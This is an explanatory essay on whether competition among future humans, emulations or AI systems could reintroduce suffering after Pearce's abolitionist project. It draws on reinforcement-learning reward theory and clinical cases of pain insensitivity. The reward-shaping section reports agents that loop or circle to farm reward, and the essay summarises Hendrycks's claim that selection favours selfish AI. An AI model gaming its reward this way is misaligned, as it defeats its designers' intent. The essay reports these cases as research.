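# Would Darwinian competition bring suffering back among future agents?

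## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to come about?

The abolitionist project is a programme for ending all involuntary suffering, in humans and other animals, by redesigning the biology of feeling. The British philosopher David Pearce, in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would remove unpleasant experience from the living world over the next thousand years or so. Even if the programme succeeded, its results might not last. Natural selection produced suffering. If minds that can suffer get more done or leave more descendants than minds that cannot, competition might bring suffering back among people, software copies of human brains, or AI systems.

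Pearce thinks unpleasant feelings such as pain, fear, jealousy and low mood exist because they pushed our ancestors towards behaviour that left more descendants, whatever it did to their happiness. He denies that intelligent behaviour needs such feelings. *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a set of his talks published on his website HedWeb, argues that an agent has to be sensitive to differences between better and worse, but that its absolute position on the scale of feeling does not matter. So it should be possible to build minds that run on what he calls gradients of bliss, meaning motivation by differences between pleasant states. Someone with such a mind who touched a hot stove would drop from a wonderful state to a merely good one, and would pull the hand away to feel wonderful again.

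### The scale of feeling

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Hedonic zero is the point on that scale at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and suffering lies below it. Pearce (2019), in *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, gives present-day humans a range of −10 to +10 and imagines descendants who live between +70 and +100. He calls these numbers schematic, and they have no unit. On this scale, the descendants' worst moment would be better than our best, and their range would be wider than ours (30 points against 20), so there would be at least as much room for signals.

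A hedonic floor is an engineered lower limit on how bad an agent can feel, set at or above hedonic zero. In Pearce's example, the floor is +70. A floor differs from a hedonic set-point, which is the partly heritable level of mood a person tends to return to. Someone with a very high set-point can still be in agony from a kidney stone. Raising set-points would make suffering rarer, but abolishing it requires a floor.

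The set-point also differs from the hedonic treadmill, the adaptation that returns people towards their set-point after good or bad events. If well-being works like a thermostat, an image Pearce uses himself, the set-point is the temperature on the dial and the treadmill is the machinery that returns the room to it. Pearce often conflates the two, most obviously in his stock phrase about "recalibrating" the treadmill. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, an essay written with AI help, traces them to separate literatures. Brickman and Campbell described the treadmill in 1971 and made no claim about genes. Lykken and Tellegen proposed the genetic set-point in 1996, from twin studies in which genes accounted for 44–52% of the variation in well-being, while income, education, marriage and social status accounted for under 3%. Later research has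 weakened both ideas. Headey, for instance, found in German panel data that people's life goals and religious practice can change their well-being for the long term.

Pearce wants to raise the hedonic set-point but keep the treadmill, so that people still respond to events. He can hope to raise it by editing genes because it is partly heritable. But heritability would also let selection lower it again if people with lower set-points had more children.

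Pearce accepts this style of reasoning in at least one case. In the 2007 talks on HedWeb, he rejects wireheading, the direct electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, as a general solution partly because wireheads would not want to raise baby wireheads. Selection would work against the practice, so it is not evolutionarily stable. (A trait is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it.) The worry is that gradients of bliss would fail the same test by losing to designs that include pain. A text on Pearce's site, HedWeb (2014), grants that natural selection has not favoured a motivational system of that kind so far. Perhaps blind mutation never produced one, or perhaps such a system does lose to designs that include pain.

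### When selection operates

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes the conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary. Later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from, which is inheritance in a loose sense. And different variants must spread at different rates, that is, they must differ in fitness, the expected rate at which a type of agent leaves copies or descendants. None of this mentions DNA. Hendrycks points to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, which contains no biology either:

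$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar{w}}$$

Let $z_i$ be the share of its time that agent $i$ spends below hedonic zero, $w_i$ the number of copies or descendants it leaves, and $\bar{w}$ the average of $w_i$. The Price equation gives the change in the average share of time spent suffering, $\Delta\bar{z}$, as $\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$. The first term on the right is positive if agents that suffer more also tend to leave more copies. The second covers any average difference $\Delta z_i$ between agent $i$'s offspring and agent $i$ itself, whether from mutation or an engineer's edits. Suffering becomes more common only if the two terms add up to more than zero. The equation holds for any trait, so finding the sign of the first term takes evidence about what suffering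 does for an agent.

Given time, even a small reproductive advantage can make a rare type common. Suppose one agent in a million belongs to a type that leaves 1% more copies per generation than everybody else. That type will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, which is about 35,000 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, and under four years for software that somebody copies once a day.

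People already meet the three conditions. They differ in mood and in sensitivity to pain, these differences are partly inherited, and some people have more children than others. Gene editing alone would not change that. In his reply to this objection on HedWeb, Pearce concedes that selection pressure will last as long as ageing and death do, but he expects it to favour different traits once informed parents choose their children's genes.

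An emulation, or em, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Nobody has made one. Emulations would vary because they would come from different people and because their operators could edit them. They would inherit traits through file copying, and how many copies each had would depend on who was willing to pay for them. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) points out that an emulation's mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. If investors owned the emulations and wanted the highest return, they would choose whichever feelings made the workers most productive. The pressure to do so would be strongest in a Malthusian economy, where population grows until income falls to the cost of staying alive or running. There, an emulation with a slightly less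 productive temperament could not cover the cost of its own hardware.

AI systems already come close to meeting the conditions, with people doing most of the copying. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and adapt one another's by further training. They found family trees of very uneven size. Models resembled others in their own family more than those outside it, and some traits shifted in a consistent direction over the generations, for example from multilingual to English-only. This is decent evidence of variation and inheritance. It is little evidence on whether the traits themselves made some models spread faster, and the traits studied, such as licences, languages and documentation, have nothing to do with feeling.

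The same caution applies to Hendrycks, who argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system consciously intends it. A system could be selfish in this sense and feel nothing. If he is right, selection among AI systems is likely and may reward things nobody would have chosen, but it does not follow that those systems would feel pain.

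### The chain

Asked whether a future civilisation might forget what suffering is, Pearce agreed that forgetting too early would carry a risk of recurrence. He found it hard, though, to imagine anyone who lived above +70 wanting to explore the +60s, let alone go below zero. The Darwinian worry does not need anybody to want that. It needs four things to be true together:

1. Competition continues among agents that vary and that copy themselves or have offspring.
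2. Designs with states below hedonic zero reproduce faster than designs without them.
3. Those states are real feelings, and not only internal signals that do the same job.
4. Nobody prevents the outcome.

Any one of these four conditions can fail while the other three hold. The first would fail in a population that had stopped reproducing, or whose members were all identical and stayed that way. Ordinary economic rivalry meets the first condition only if it determines which kinds of mind get copied.

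The second condition holds only if a design that includes pain outperforms the best available design without it, and by enough to outweigh any distraction, despair or breakdown the pain causes. Showing that pain is useful compared with feeling nothing or with permanent ecstasy would not establish this. Bostrom leaves the question open. He can imagine either an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes or joyful eagerness being the most productive attitude in most jobs.

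The third condition matters most for machines. In machine learning, reward is the number that training pushes a system to increase, and a negative reward is a smaller number. Whether anything feels bad when the number drops is a separate question. Pearce doubts that it does. In posts collected on his site as HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), he holds that classical digital computers cannot combine their processing into a single subject of experience, and he calls digital mind "an oxymoron". If he is right, this condition is not met for AI systems or emulations on such computers, however selection shapes them, and only biological minds remain at risk. He adds that people who share his view had better make sure they are not making a catastrophic moral error.

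The fourth condition depends on politics and institutions. The extreme case is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, notes that such a power could steer a population away from bad evolutionary paths by deliberately changing which traits are advantageous. A singleton could be a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship or a machine. Competition could continue under it, so the fourth condition could fail even if the first held. Bostrom also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

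The worry requires all four conditions to hold, so we should be less confident in it than in any one of them. Someone who gives the first condition an 80% chance, and each later one an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance.

### Three bad outcomes

People who worry about how competition might affect the future of feeling fear different outcomes, and Bostrom's discussion is useful because he distinguishes them.

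In one scenario, suffering returns. There are minds that feel things, and much of what they feel is below hedonic zero. Bostrom imagines a worker on a literal treadmill, set steep, with a pounding heart, who will get no break until dying 49 years from now.

In another scenario, both enjoyment and suffering disappear. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain may not be the most effective way to motivate a complex artificial agent. The agent might instead act on an explicit statement of its goals, with nothing that corresponds to pleasure or pain. It could still be conscious, but its experiences would be neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

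In the last outcome, consciousness itself disappears. Competition produces systems less and less like brains, until the work is done by systems that feel nothing. Bostrom uses "eudaemonic", more often spelled "eudaimonic", to describe agents that keep consciousness and activities they value for their own sake. Such agents would disappear in the second and third outcomes.

Only the return of suffering would undo the abolitionist project. A world without enjoyment, or without consciousness, would contain no suffering, so it would meet the literal aim of Pearce's programme, but it would lack the bliss he wants to replace suffering with. How bad that is depends on one's values. Pearce says that maximising happiness is less morally urgent than abolishing suffering. Bostrom says that the future could lose almost all its value if the workforce were unconscious.

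The outcomes also require different evidence, and evidence for one can count against another. Suppose somebody showed that competition removes every mental feature that gives no net competitive advantage. If all feelings turned out to be such features, that would be a reason to expect minds that feel nothing, and therefore to doubt that they would suffer.

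## Can an agent be motivated without ever feeling bad?

Pearce thinks so, because he holds that only differences in feeling guide behaviour. In a talk in Zagreb, *The Reproductive Revolution* (BLTC, 2008), he argued that a contrast as slight as that between "wonderful" and "not-quite-as-wonderful" could be enough to motivate an agent.

Pearce points to some people with chronic pain syndrome, who always feel bad but are still motivated by differences in how bad they feel. Our descendants might likewise be motivated by differences in how good they feel, without ever feeling bad.

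Pearce doubts that someone who never felt bad would be too contented to be careful. He argues that the happiest people today tend to be the most motivated, and depressed people the least. Opiates produce a lazy happiness, but high activity in the brain's dopamine system goes with planning and drive. This is weak support for a hedonic floor, because today's cheerful, driven people still feel pain when they touch a hot stove. They show only that motivation is compatible with a high hedonic set-point, or average mood.

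The talk's second claim needs a separate defence. Pearce expects that something with the function of discontent, or even of anxiety, may survive in our descendants, but he thinks biotechnology could separate that function from the unpleasantness. He is therefore claiming first that differences between feelings are enough to guide behaviour, and second that engineers could make the feelings more pleasant while the differences still guide behaviour. There is a mathematical argument for the first claim, but the second depends on what makes a state feel bad.

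### Adding a constant to every reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, acts again, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Later rewards usually count for less. The agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The discounted total is called the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

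Suppose the task never ends, and we add a constant $c$ to every reward. The new return is

$$G' = G + c\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = G + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The extra term does not depend on the agent's actions, so every policy (a rule for choosing actions) gains the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that earns −3 at every step has a return of −30, and one that earns −4.5 has a return of −45. If we add 8 to every reward, all the rewards become positive and the returns become 50 and 35. The first policy's return is still higher by 15.

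Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either. So we can turn Pearce's schematic human range of −10 to +10 into his +70 to +100 by multiplying by 1.5 and adding 85. In an endless task, the best policy is the same under both sets of rewards.

Programmers already use both positive and negative rewards. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) gives several examples. In some maze tasks, the agent gets a positive reward at the goal and zero everywhere else. In a well-known pole-balancing task, it gets 0 until the pole falls and then −1. One simulated mouse got 1 for reaching its goal, −1 for hitting a wall and −0.1 for anything else. Tomasik also gives the version of the argument for a life of fixed length $T$, where the constant adds $Tc$ to every total and the best actions again stay the same.

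### Tasks and lives that can end

When we compare policies, a constant added to each step's reward cancels out only if every policy collects it equally often. Suppose each step of a task gives a reward of −1 and finishing gives a reward of 10, with no discounting. An agent that finishes in 5 steps scores 5, and one that takes 20 steps scores −10. Adding 2 to each step's reward raises these scores to 15 and 30, so the slower agent now scores higher.

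| | Finish in 5 steps | Finish in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| 2 per step until the finish | 5 + 10 = 15 | −10 + 40 = 30 |
| 2 in all 20 periods, before and after finishing | 5 + 40 = 45 | −10 + 40 = 30 |

If the bonus stops when the agent finishes, the agent scores higher by taking longer. This is true of any bonus above 1 per step, because it more than offsets the penalty for the step. If the bonus continues after the finish, both agents collect a bonus of 40, and the faster one scores higher again.

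A raised hedonic set-point works like the bottom row. It would lift people's mood both during and after washing the dishes, so it would give them no reason to prolong the task. The middle row is more like a design in which work is blissful and the bliss ends when work stops.

A large upward shift in all rewards does change some choices if the agent can die. Tomasik points out that an agent that could end its own life would care a great deal about the sign of its rewards. If it valued death at 0, it would die as soon as possible when its rewards were all negative and try to live as long as possible when they were positive. Suppose an agent has 1,000 periods left, with an average reward of 0.5 each, or 500 in total. It can take a gamble that gives a reward of 20 and carries a 1% risk of immediate death. The risk lowers its expected total by about 5, so it should accept. Adding 80 to every period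 raises the total to 80,500. The same risk then lowers the expected total by about 805, so the agent should refuse.

So uniformly happier agents may be more careful with their lives rather than more reckless. Whether this caution helps or harms their fitness depends on how much risk reproduction requires in their world. Dreamless sleep could raise the same problem, because someone who lived at +85 and counted sleep as 0 would have a reason to stay awake that someone living at 0 lacks.

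A designer might be able to correct for this. As Tomasik notes, an agent can't learn the value of its own death from experience, so that value depends on the agent's initial settings. If the designer raised it by the value of the future the agent would lose, the agent would make its original choices again. The human equivalent is less clear. A person at +85 would have to regard death as calmly as we do at our own level.

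### Which extra rewards are harmless?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the wider question of when a designer can add rewards without changing the best policy. Designers often want to do this to guide a slow learner, a practice called reward shaping, but it can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in a set of slides on the paper with the same title, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If we add 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can go forward and back for ever, gaining 1 point each time. Something similar happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal without punishing it for cycling away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres.

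The remedy is to charge 3 for each step away from the goal. More generally, give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and let the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an extra reward of this form never changes which policies are best. Over a path of $n$ steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

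In an endless task with bounded potentials, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The rest depends only on where the agent started, which it can't change. Klassen adds that the result also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters because real agents are rarely perfect.

Adding a constant $c$ is the special case in which every state has the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$, so that $F$ equals $c$ at every step. When a task ends, the leftover term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ depends on the finishing time $n$, so the agent has a reason to change when it finishes. One fix is to keep giving the bonus after the finish. Another is to give the finishing state a potential of zero, so that the agent receives all the later bonuses at once when it finishes. In the undiscounted example above, an agent that finished after 5 steps would get 30 extra for the 15 periods it had left, and would again score 45.

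Another limit concerns learning. The theorem compares policies by the rewards they actually earn, but a learner has only its estimates. Suppose an agent always picks the option it expects most from, and starts by expecting 0 from everything. One option pays −9 and another −2. It tries the first, gets less than it expected, and moves on to the second. If both rewards are raised by 80, the first option pays 71. The agent still expects 0 from the second, so it never tries it and never finds out that it pays 78. Raising the agent's starting expectations by 80 as well fixes the problem. Similarly, an engineer who raised the whole scale of human feeling would have to make a matching increase in what people expect from things they haven't tried.

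### Schubert's injured robot

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, claimed in *The Emotion Machine* that a mind could not learn to avoid injuries or care for them through positive reinforcement alone. Lenhart Schubert, who taught a university course called "Machines and Consciousness", tested this claim in his lecture notes, *Marvin Minsky, The Emotion Machine, chapter 3*, by imagining trying to build a robot that learns only from pleasure.

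If the robot enjoys caring for an injured leg until it heals, it will try to get hurt so that it can enjoy the nursing. If it instead enjoys noticing that it has just escaped injury, it will look for danger to escape from. A third robot is happier the safer it feels, but Schubert asks what would stop it from neglecting an accidental injury. "This may be solvable, but it doesn't look easy", he concludes.

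The first two robots have the same fault as the bicycle. They get paid for the way back to health and pay nothing for the way down. We can fix this without using a negative number. Let the robot receive 90 in every period in which it is sound, 75 while it is tending an injury, and 70 while it is neglecting one, and suppose that three periods of care repair the leg. Over ten periods:

- staying sound earns 900;
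- getting hurt and tending the leg earns 3 × 75 + 7 × 90 = 855;
- getting hurt and ignoring it earns 700.

The robot has reason to avoid injury and to look after any injury it can't avoid. It gets nothing extra for narrow escapes, so it doesn't seek them out. Even if tending the leg were less pleasant at the time than ignoring it, say 68 against 70, a robot that looked ahead would still tend it, for a total of 834.

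These numbers are an answer to Minsky's claim as far as preferences go, but they don't determine how fast the robot drops what it is doing when something goes wrong. Pain is very good at making people do that, and pleasure might be able to do it too. Minsky suggests in *From Pain to Suffering* that the two may share some of their machinery, since both narrow attention and put one goal ahead of the rest. Perhaps, then, a sudden drop from 90 to 70 could seize the robot's attention. But a state that seizes attention, pushes every other plan aside and makes the robot desperate to change it begins to resemble pain.

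### Does the pain remain if nothing changes?

Schubert saw this difficulty. His last suggestion was to move the zero point of the scale, so that an injured robot feels fairly good and an uninjured one feels better. But if this doesn't change the robot's behaviour, it will still yell for help when injured, and it is unclear whether the pain is gone or has only been given a different number.

In his 2014 paper, Tomasik says it seems absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering should depend on a minus sign, especially since a computer stores negative numbers as strings of zeros and ones, like any other number. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, a later essay on his website Reducing Suffering, he bases the objection on functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects. If a shift changes none of those causes and effects, a functionalist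 has to conclude that it doesn't change the feelings either.

He uses an example to show that the scores don't establish whether a state feels good or bad. A severe headache, a mild headache, no headache, and pleasant music could be scored −6, −2, −1 and 0, or equally +1042, +1046, +1047 and +1048. Both sets describe somebody who makes the same choices, and switching from the first to the second doesn't make a headache enjoyable.

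This leaves Pearce with a dilemma. If the shift changes how the mind works, the mathematics no longer guarantees that the new mind will do as well as the old one. If the shift doesn't change how the mind works, a functionalist will say that the agony is still there.

Pearce takes the second option and rejects functionalism. He thinks how a state feels depends on its physical make-up, which is also why he doubts that digital computers feel anything. If he is right, engineers could change how a state feels without changing its function. Selection acts on what agents do, so two kinds of mind that behaved identically and used the same resources would leave equally many descendants, even if one were in bliss wherever the other was in agony. The covariance between suffering and reproduction in the Price equation would be zero. Selection would tend neither to bring suffering back nor to keep it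 out, and a mutation that restored the agony could spread by luck.

A functionalist can also accept much of Pearce's programme. Functionalism implies that a happy mind must work differently, but not that it must work worse. Reducing Suffering concedes that people with different set-points must have brains that work differently, yet most of them can hold down a job. Similarly, a teacher can get a class through its maths tests by being entertaining or by threatening to fail people, and the results may be similar enough. Tomasik therefore thinks that large reductions in suffering are probably possible. He doubts that a working civilisation could eliminate it, because he expects that one would always need some systems that react to bad news much as animals in pain do.

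How far gradients of bliss could still motivate an agent without it ever feeling bad depends on which functional difference separates pleasure from pain. Tomasik considers several possible differences and finds none satisfactory.

One test is whether the agent would rather have the experience than no experience at all. Pearce's descendants would pass, since they would be glad of every moment, even those at +70. But this test makes the answer depend on whether the agent can choose to stop existing. Tomasik says that he would still tell pain from pleasure if he knew exactly when he was going to die, and that a simple learning agent has no concept of death.

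Another candidate is the difference between seeking and avoiding, but the two are hard to distinguish. An agent balancing a pole behaves the same way whether it is seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one. Evolved brains seem to use partly separate systems for reward and punishment. This may explain why the distinction is so vivid for us, but it doesn't show that every mind must draw it.

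On the account that most threatens Pearce's view, pleasure means things are good enough and pain means something has to change. A descendant with a burning hand would need something to change at once, so if this is all suffering is, the descendant is suffering, whatever number we attach to the state. One counterexample is a mildly painful dental cleaning, which hurts even though the patient is content to sit still until it is over. Tomasik replies that the patient persistently wishes it would stop but suppresses the wish.

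The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that felt cravings may drive us towards gains as well as away from losses. If so, a craving may be what moves someone from "not-quite-as-wonderful" to "wonderful". If cravings are themselves unpleasant, even the motivation to move from a good state to a better one would involve feeling bad. It is open to doubt both that cravings play this role and that they are unpleasant. People often reach for a second helping of something delicious without seeming to suffer in between.

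The functionalist objection defeats the shift argument as a proof that bliss can replace pain. The mathematics shows that in an endless task, whether rewards are positive or negative makes no difference to the agent's behavior, so it can't show that shifting them from negative to positive changes how anything feels. A good replacement for pain may still be possible, but engineers would have to change how the mind works and then check how well the new mind performs.

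### Disappointment at the top of the scale

According to some theories, how an agent feels depends on the difference between what it gets and what it expected. If they are right, raising every reward by the same amount would help only until the agent's expectations caught up. Suppose an agent expects 5 and gets 4, a shortfall of 1. If every reward rises by 80, the agent will eventually expect 85 and get 84, which is the same shortfall.

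Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this idea into a formula. Let $\hat V(h)$ be the agent's estimate of its future rewards, given its history $h$, and let $h'$ be the history one step later. Its happiness at that step is

$$r + \gamma\,\hat V(h') - \hat V(h),$$

which researchers call the temporal-difference error. An agent is happy when this is positive and unhappy when it is negative. The formula covers news about the future as well as present rewards. In one of their examples, a relaxed airline passenger gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a small gain, but her expectations have collapsed, so she is unhappy overall.

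If every reward rises by $d$ and the agent learns this, both of its estimates rise by $d/(1-\gamma)$. The change in happiness is

$$d + \frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma} - \frac{d}{1-\gamma} = 0.$$

Daswani and Leike also proved that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Only luck can still surprise it, and good and bad luck cancel out on average. They connect this with the hedonic treadmill. People who win a lottery or lose the use of their legs learn to predict their new lives correctly and are no longer surprised by them.

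*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) also gives prediction errors this role, arguing that emotions in general are manifestations of temporal-difference processing. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, describes other models that tie emotion to the estimated value of a situation or to the reward itself. A constant shift doesn't affect the models based on temporal differences, but it does affect those based on value, so on a value-based theory, raising the scale could actually make an agent feel better.

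Pearce can draw a good reply from Daswani and Leike's own paper. They distinguish happiness from pleasure, which they identify with reward, and leave open whether anybody consciously experiences either. An agent whose rewards were shifted upward would have more pleasure, in their sense, at every step, but the same happiness. Pearce wants to raise how good experience feels from moment to moment, which may be closer to what they call pleasure.

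Daswani and Leike's data don't show whether their formula or reward alone better predicts happiness. They used a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and reported every few trials how happy they were. After excluding some participants, they found that their formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the answers, compared with 0.59 for predictions from reward alone. They call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the experiment was close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

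Set-points are a bigger problem for the pure prediction-error theory. Daswani and Leike admit that their definition doesn't explain why people have different baseline levels of happiness, and suggest that brain chemistry might move the baseline. If it can, an agent could be motivated without ever feeling bad, as Pearce proposes. For example, if feeling is a baseline plus a prediction error, a disappointment of 1 would take somebody from +85 to +84, which still feels very good.

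Reducing Suffering gives another argument against the pure theory. Dopamine seems to track changes in expected reward. Once a monkey has learned that a tone comes before juice, its dopamine spikes at the tone. But judging from our own case, the enjoyment comes with drinking the juice. Tomasik also asks us to imagine someone locked into a single state of enjoyment for a long time. Nothing gets better for them, but it would be odd to say they are not happy.

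Suppose the pure theory is nevertheless true. An agent could then avoid disappointment by always expecting the worst. If its estimate stays fixed below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward, every step is a pleasant surprise. Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent wouldn't act sensibly, because it would have stopped learning what is worth doing. In one of their examples, a pessimist stays where it is and earns 0 for ever, while an optimist accepts a single reward of −1 and then earns 2 at every step. Selection would presumably favour the optimist. An agent could also avoid disappointment by living in a perfectly predictable world and knowing it completely, but its happiness would then be exactly zero. An agent competing with other clever agents is unlikely to live in such a world.

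On the pure theory, almost any agent that learned in an uncertain world would sometimes feel bad, whatever its designers did. The abolitionist project would therefore fail even without Darwinian selection.

### Two routes for physical pain

Sudden physical pain is the hardest case for a hedonic floor, because it is intense and requires a quick response. In BLTC's talk, Pearce expects parents to start by choosing gene variants that make their children less sensitive to pain. He mentions SCN9A, a gene for a sodium channel in the nerve cells that detect damage. He concedes that this would make pain rarer and milder without abolishing it, and that children now born unable to feel any pain face life-threatening injuries. He proposes two routes to abolishing pain, which people could combine.

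Pearce calls one of them the Cyborg Solution, in which prosthetic devices or tiny robots that feel nothing would detect and avoid damage for people. He argues that robots can already avoid harmful stimuli without feeling pain, and that humans, too, can detect damage without the usual experience of pain. Schubert's notes mention one such case, pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain clearly but don't find it unpleasant.

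If the device only warns of damage, the person still has to care enough to act. If it takes control of the hand, it also needs a way to determine when to give control back, for instance when someone must grip a hot rail to escape a fire. A device that could make such trade-offs and override the person's other plans would do much of what pain does. A functionalist might then suspect that the device itself felt pain, though Pearce would not.

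The other route is to reset the whole scale, so that a burn takes somebody from a wonderful state to a less wonderful one. The person then does the weighing instead of a separate device. But this route faces all the difficulties above, because the new mind has to respond to a burn as urgently as we do while still feeling good.

Pearce sees an advantage in the devices because they would let people have maximum bliss throughout their lives, without dipping below it for information. Under competition, that could become a weakness. If the devices did all the protecting, constant bliss would not help protect people, and selection would be less likely to preserve it than if people still used their feelings to guide what they did.

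## Do people who feel little pain or low mood cope worse?

Some people never feel pain when they hurt themselves, and a few seem to feel almost no anxiety. Their lives show what pain and anxiety do for everyone else, and so what a replacement would have to do. They aren't examples of Pearce's gradients of bliss, because they have no other feeling that serves the same functions as the ones they lack.

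### People born unable to feel pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a very rare inherited condition. It can be caused by two faulty copies of SCN9A, a sodium-channel gene. Pearce expects parents to choose milder variants of this gene. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* reports over 30 known variants that disable the channel. People with the condition often can't smell, but they feel light touch, vibration and the position of their joints normally. Other variants of the same gene cause rare disorders of extreme pain. Selection therefore already has human genetic variation to act on, towards both less and more pain.

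The injuries begin in infancy, when children bite their own tongues and lips. The essayist Gwern Branwen collects several cases in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. A toddler called Tanya bit off the tip of her finger and painted with the blood. She soon learned to get her way by pretending to bite another finger. By the age of 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. A boy in northern Pakistan walked over burning coals and stabbed himself with knives to entertain crowds. His family later told a scientist that the boy had died after leaping from a rooftop as a stunt.

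Some damage is less dramatic and comes from not feeling the small pains that make people shift their weight, turn over in their sleep or rest a twisted ankle. Miss C., a woman in Branwen's essay, apparently did none of these things, and her surgeon blamed this for the damage to her knees, hip and spine. A prosthetic that detected only burns and cuts would not have prevented this damage.

*A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists accumulated injuries as one reason affected children have a shorter life expectancy, but gives no figure. In some forms of the condition, children also can't sweat, suffer fevers and have intellectual disabilities, so the lack of pain may not explain all of their early deaths. Doctors are also more likely to hear about people who get badly hurt, so the published cases show how serious the harm can be but are a poor guide to how a typical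 person fares.

Some people with the condition do reasonably well. *Case Report*, a paper on nerve pain, describes a 37-year-old woman who had burns, minor fractures, and injuries to her eyes and tongue as a child, but no other notable medical history. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she readily calls pain and that resemble the pain of damaged nerves. So somebody born without ordinary, protective pain does not necessarily have a hedonic floor, because she can still develop pain that doesn't protect her.

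### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, seems to have lost much less by feeling little pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. Doctors noticed her at 66, after a normally painful thumb operation. She needed nothing stronger than paracetamol, even once the nerve block had worn off, and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. A year earlier, she had given the same score throughout her recovery from a hip replacement, apart from a single 1.

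She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy, optimistic, fit and active. She is married and has two children.

They attribute her condition to two genetic changes. The first is a common variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The second is a deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA in a neighbouring stretch called FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four people used for comparison, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and he is only partly insensitive to pain. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues later investigated the mechanism in *Molecular basis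 of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023).

Cameron often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury, though her wounds healed quickly. Her hip joint degenerated severely without hurting. According to Branwen, Cameron broke her arm as a child and got no treatment until it had set at a "funny angle". She also forgets words mid-sentence and loses her keys.

Her forgetfulness may be a side effect of raised anandamide rather than a result of her lack of suffering. Habib and colleagues cite animal studies in which blocking FAAH, or otherwise raising anandamide, impaired short-term memory. If her memory lapses have the same cause, engineers might find another way to reduce pain and anxiety that spares memory. Nobody has yet reproduced her condition even by raising anandamide, and drugs that inhibit FAAH have failed in clinical trials.

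Cameron is also a single case, and it is hard to tell how typical she is. Habib and colleagues suspect that doctors have missed other people like her, since she reached 66 without a diagnosis. If such people are doing well, they have little reason to see a specialist. But Matthew Hill, one of the researchers, later heard from half a dozen people with pain insensitivity, and Branwen quotes his comment that many of them "seemed nuts" compared with Cameron.

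Like the woman with nerve pain, Cameron probably has no hedonic floor. Morphine gave her severe nausea for two days, and tests found that she was less sensitive to painful heat than other people, not completely insensitive to it. Her case is therefore good evidence that someone can live well with far less pain and anxiety than most people, but weaker evidence about what would happen if both were gone.

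### Can a neutral warning replace pain?

The surgeon Paul Brand, who worked with leprosy patients in India, concluded that most of their open ulcers, blindness and missing fingers came from a loss of sensation. The patients wore down their hands and feet because they felt no pain to make them stop.

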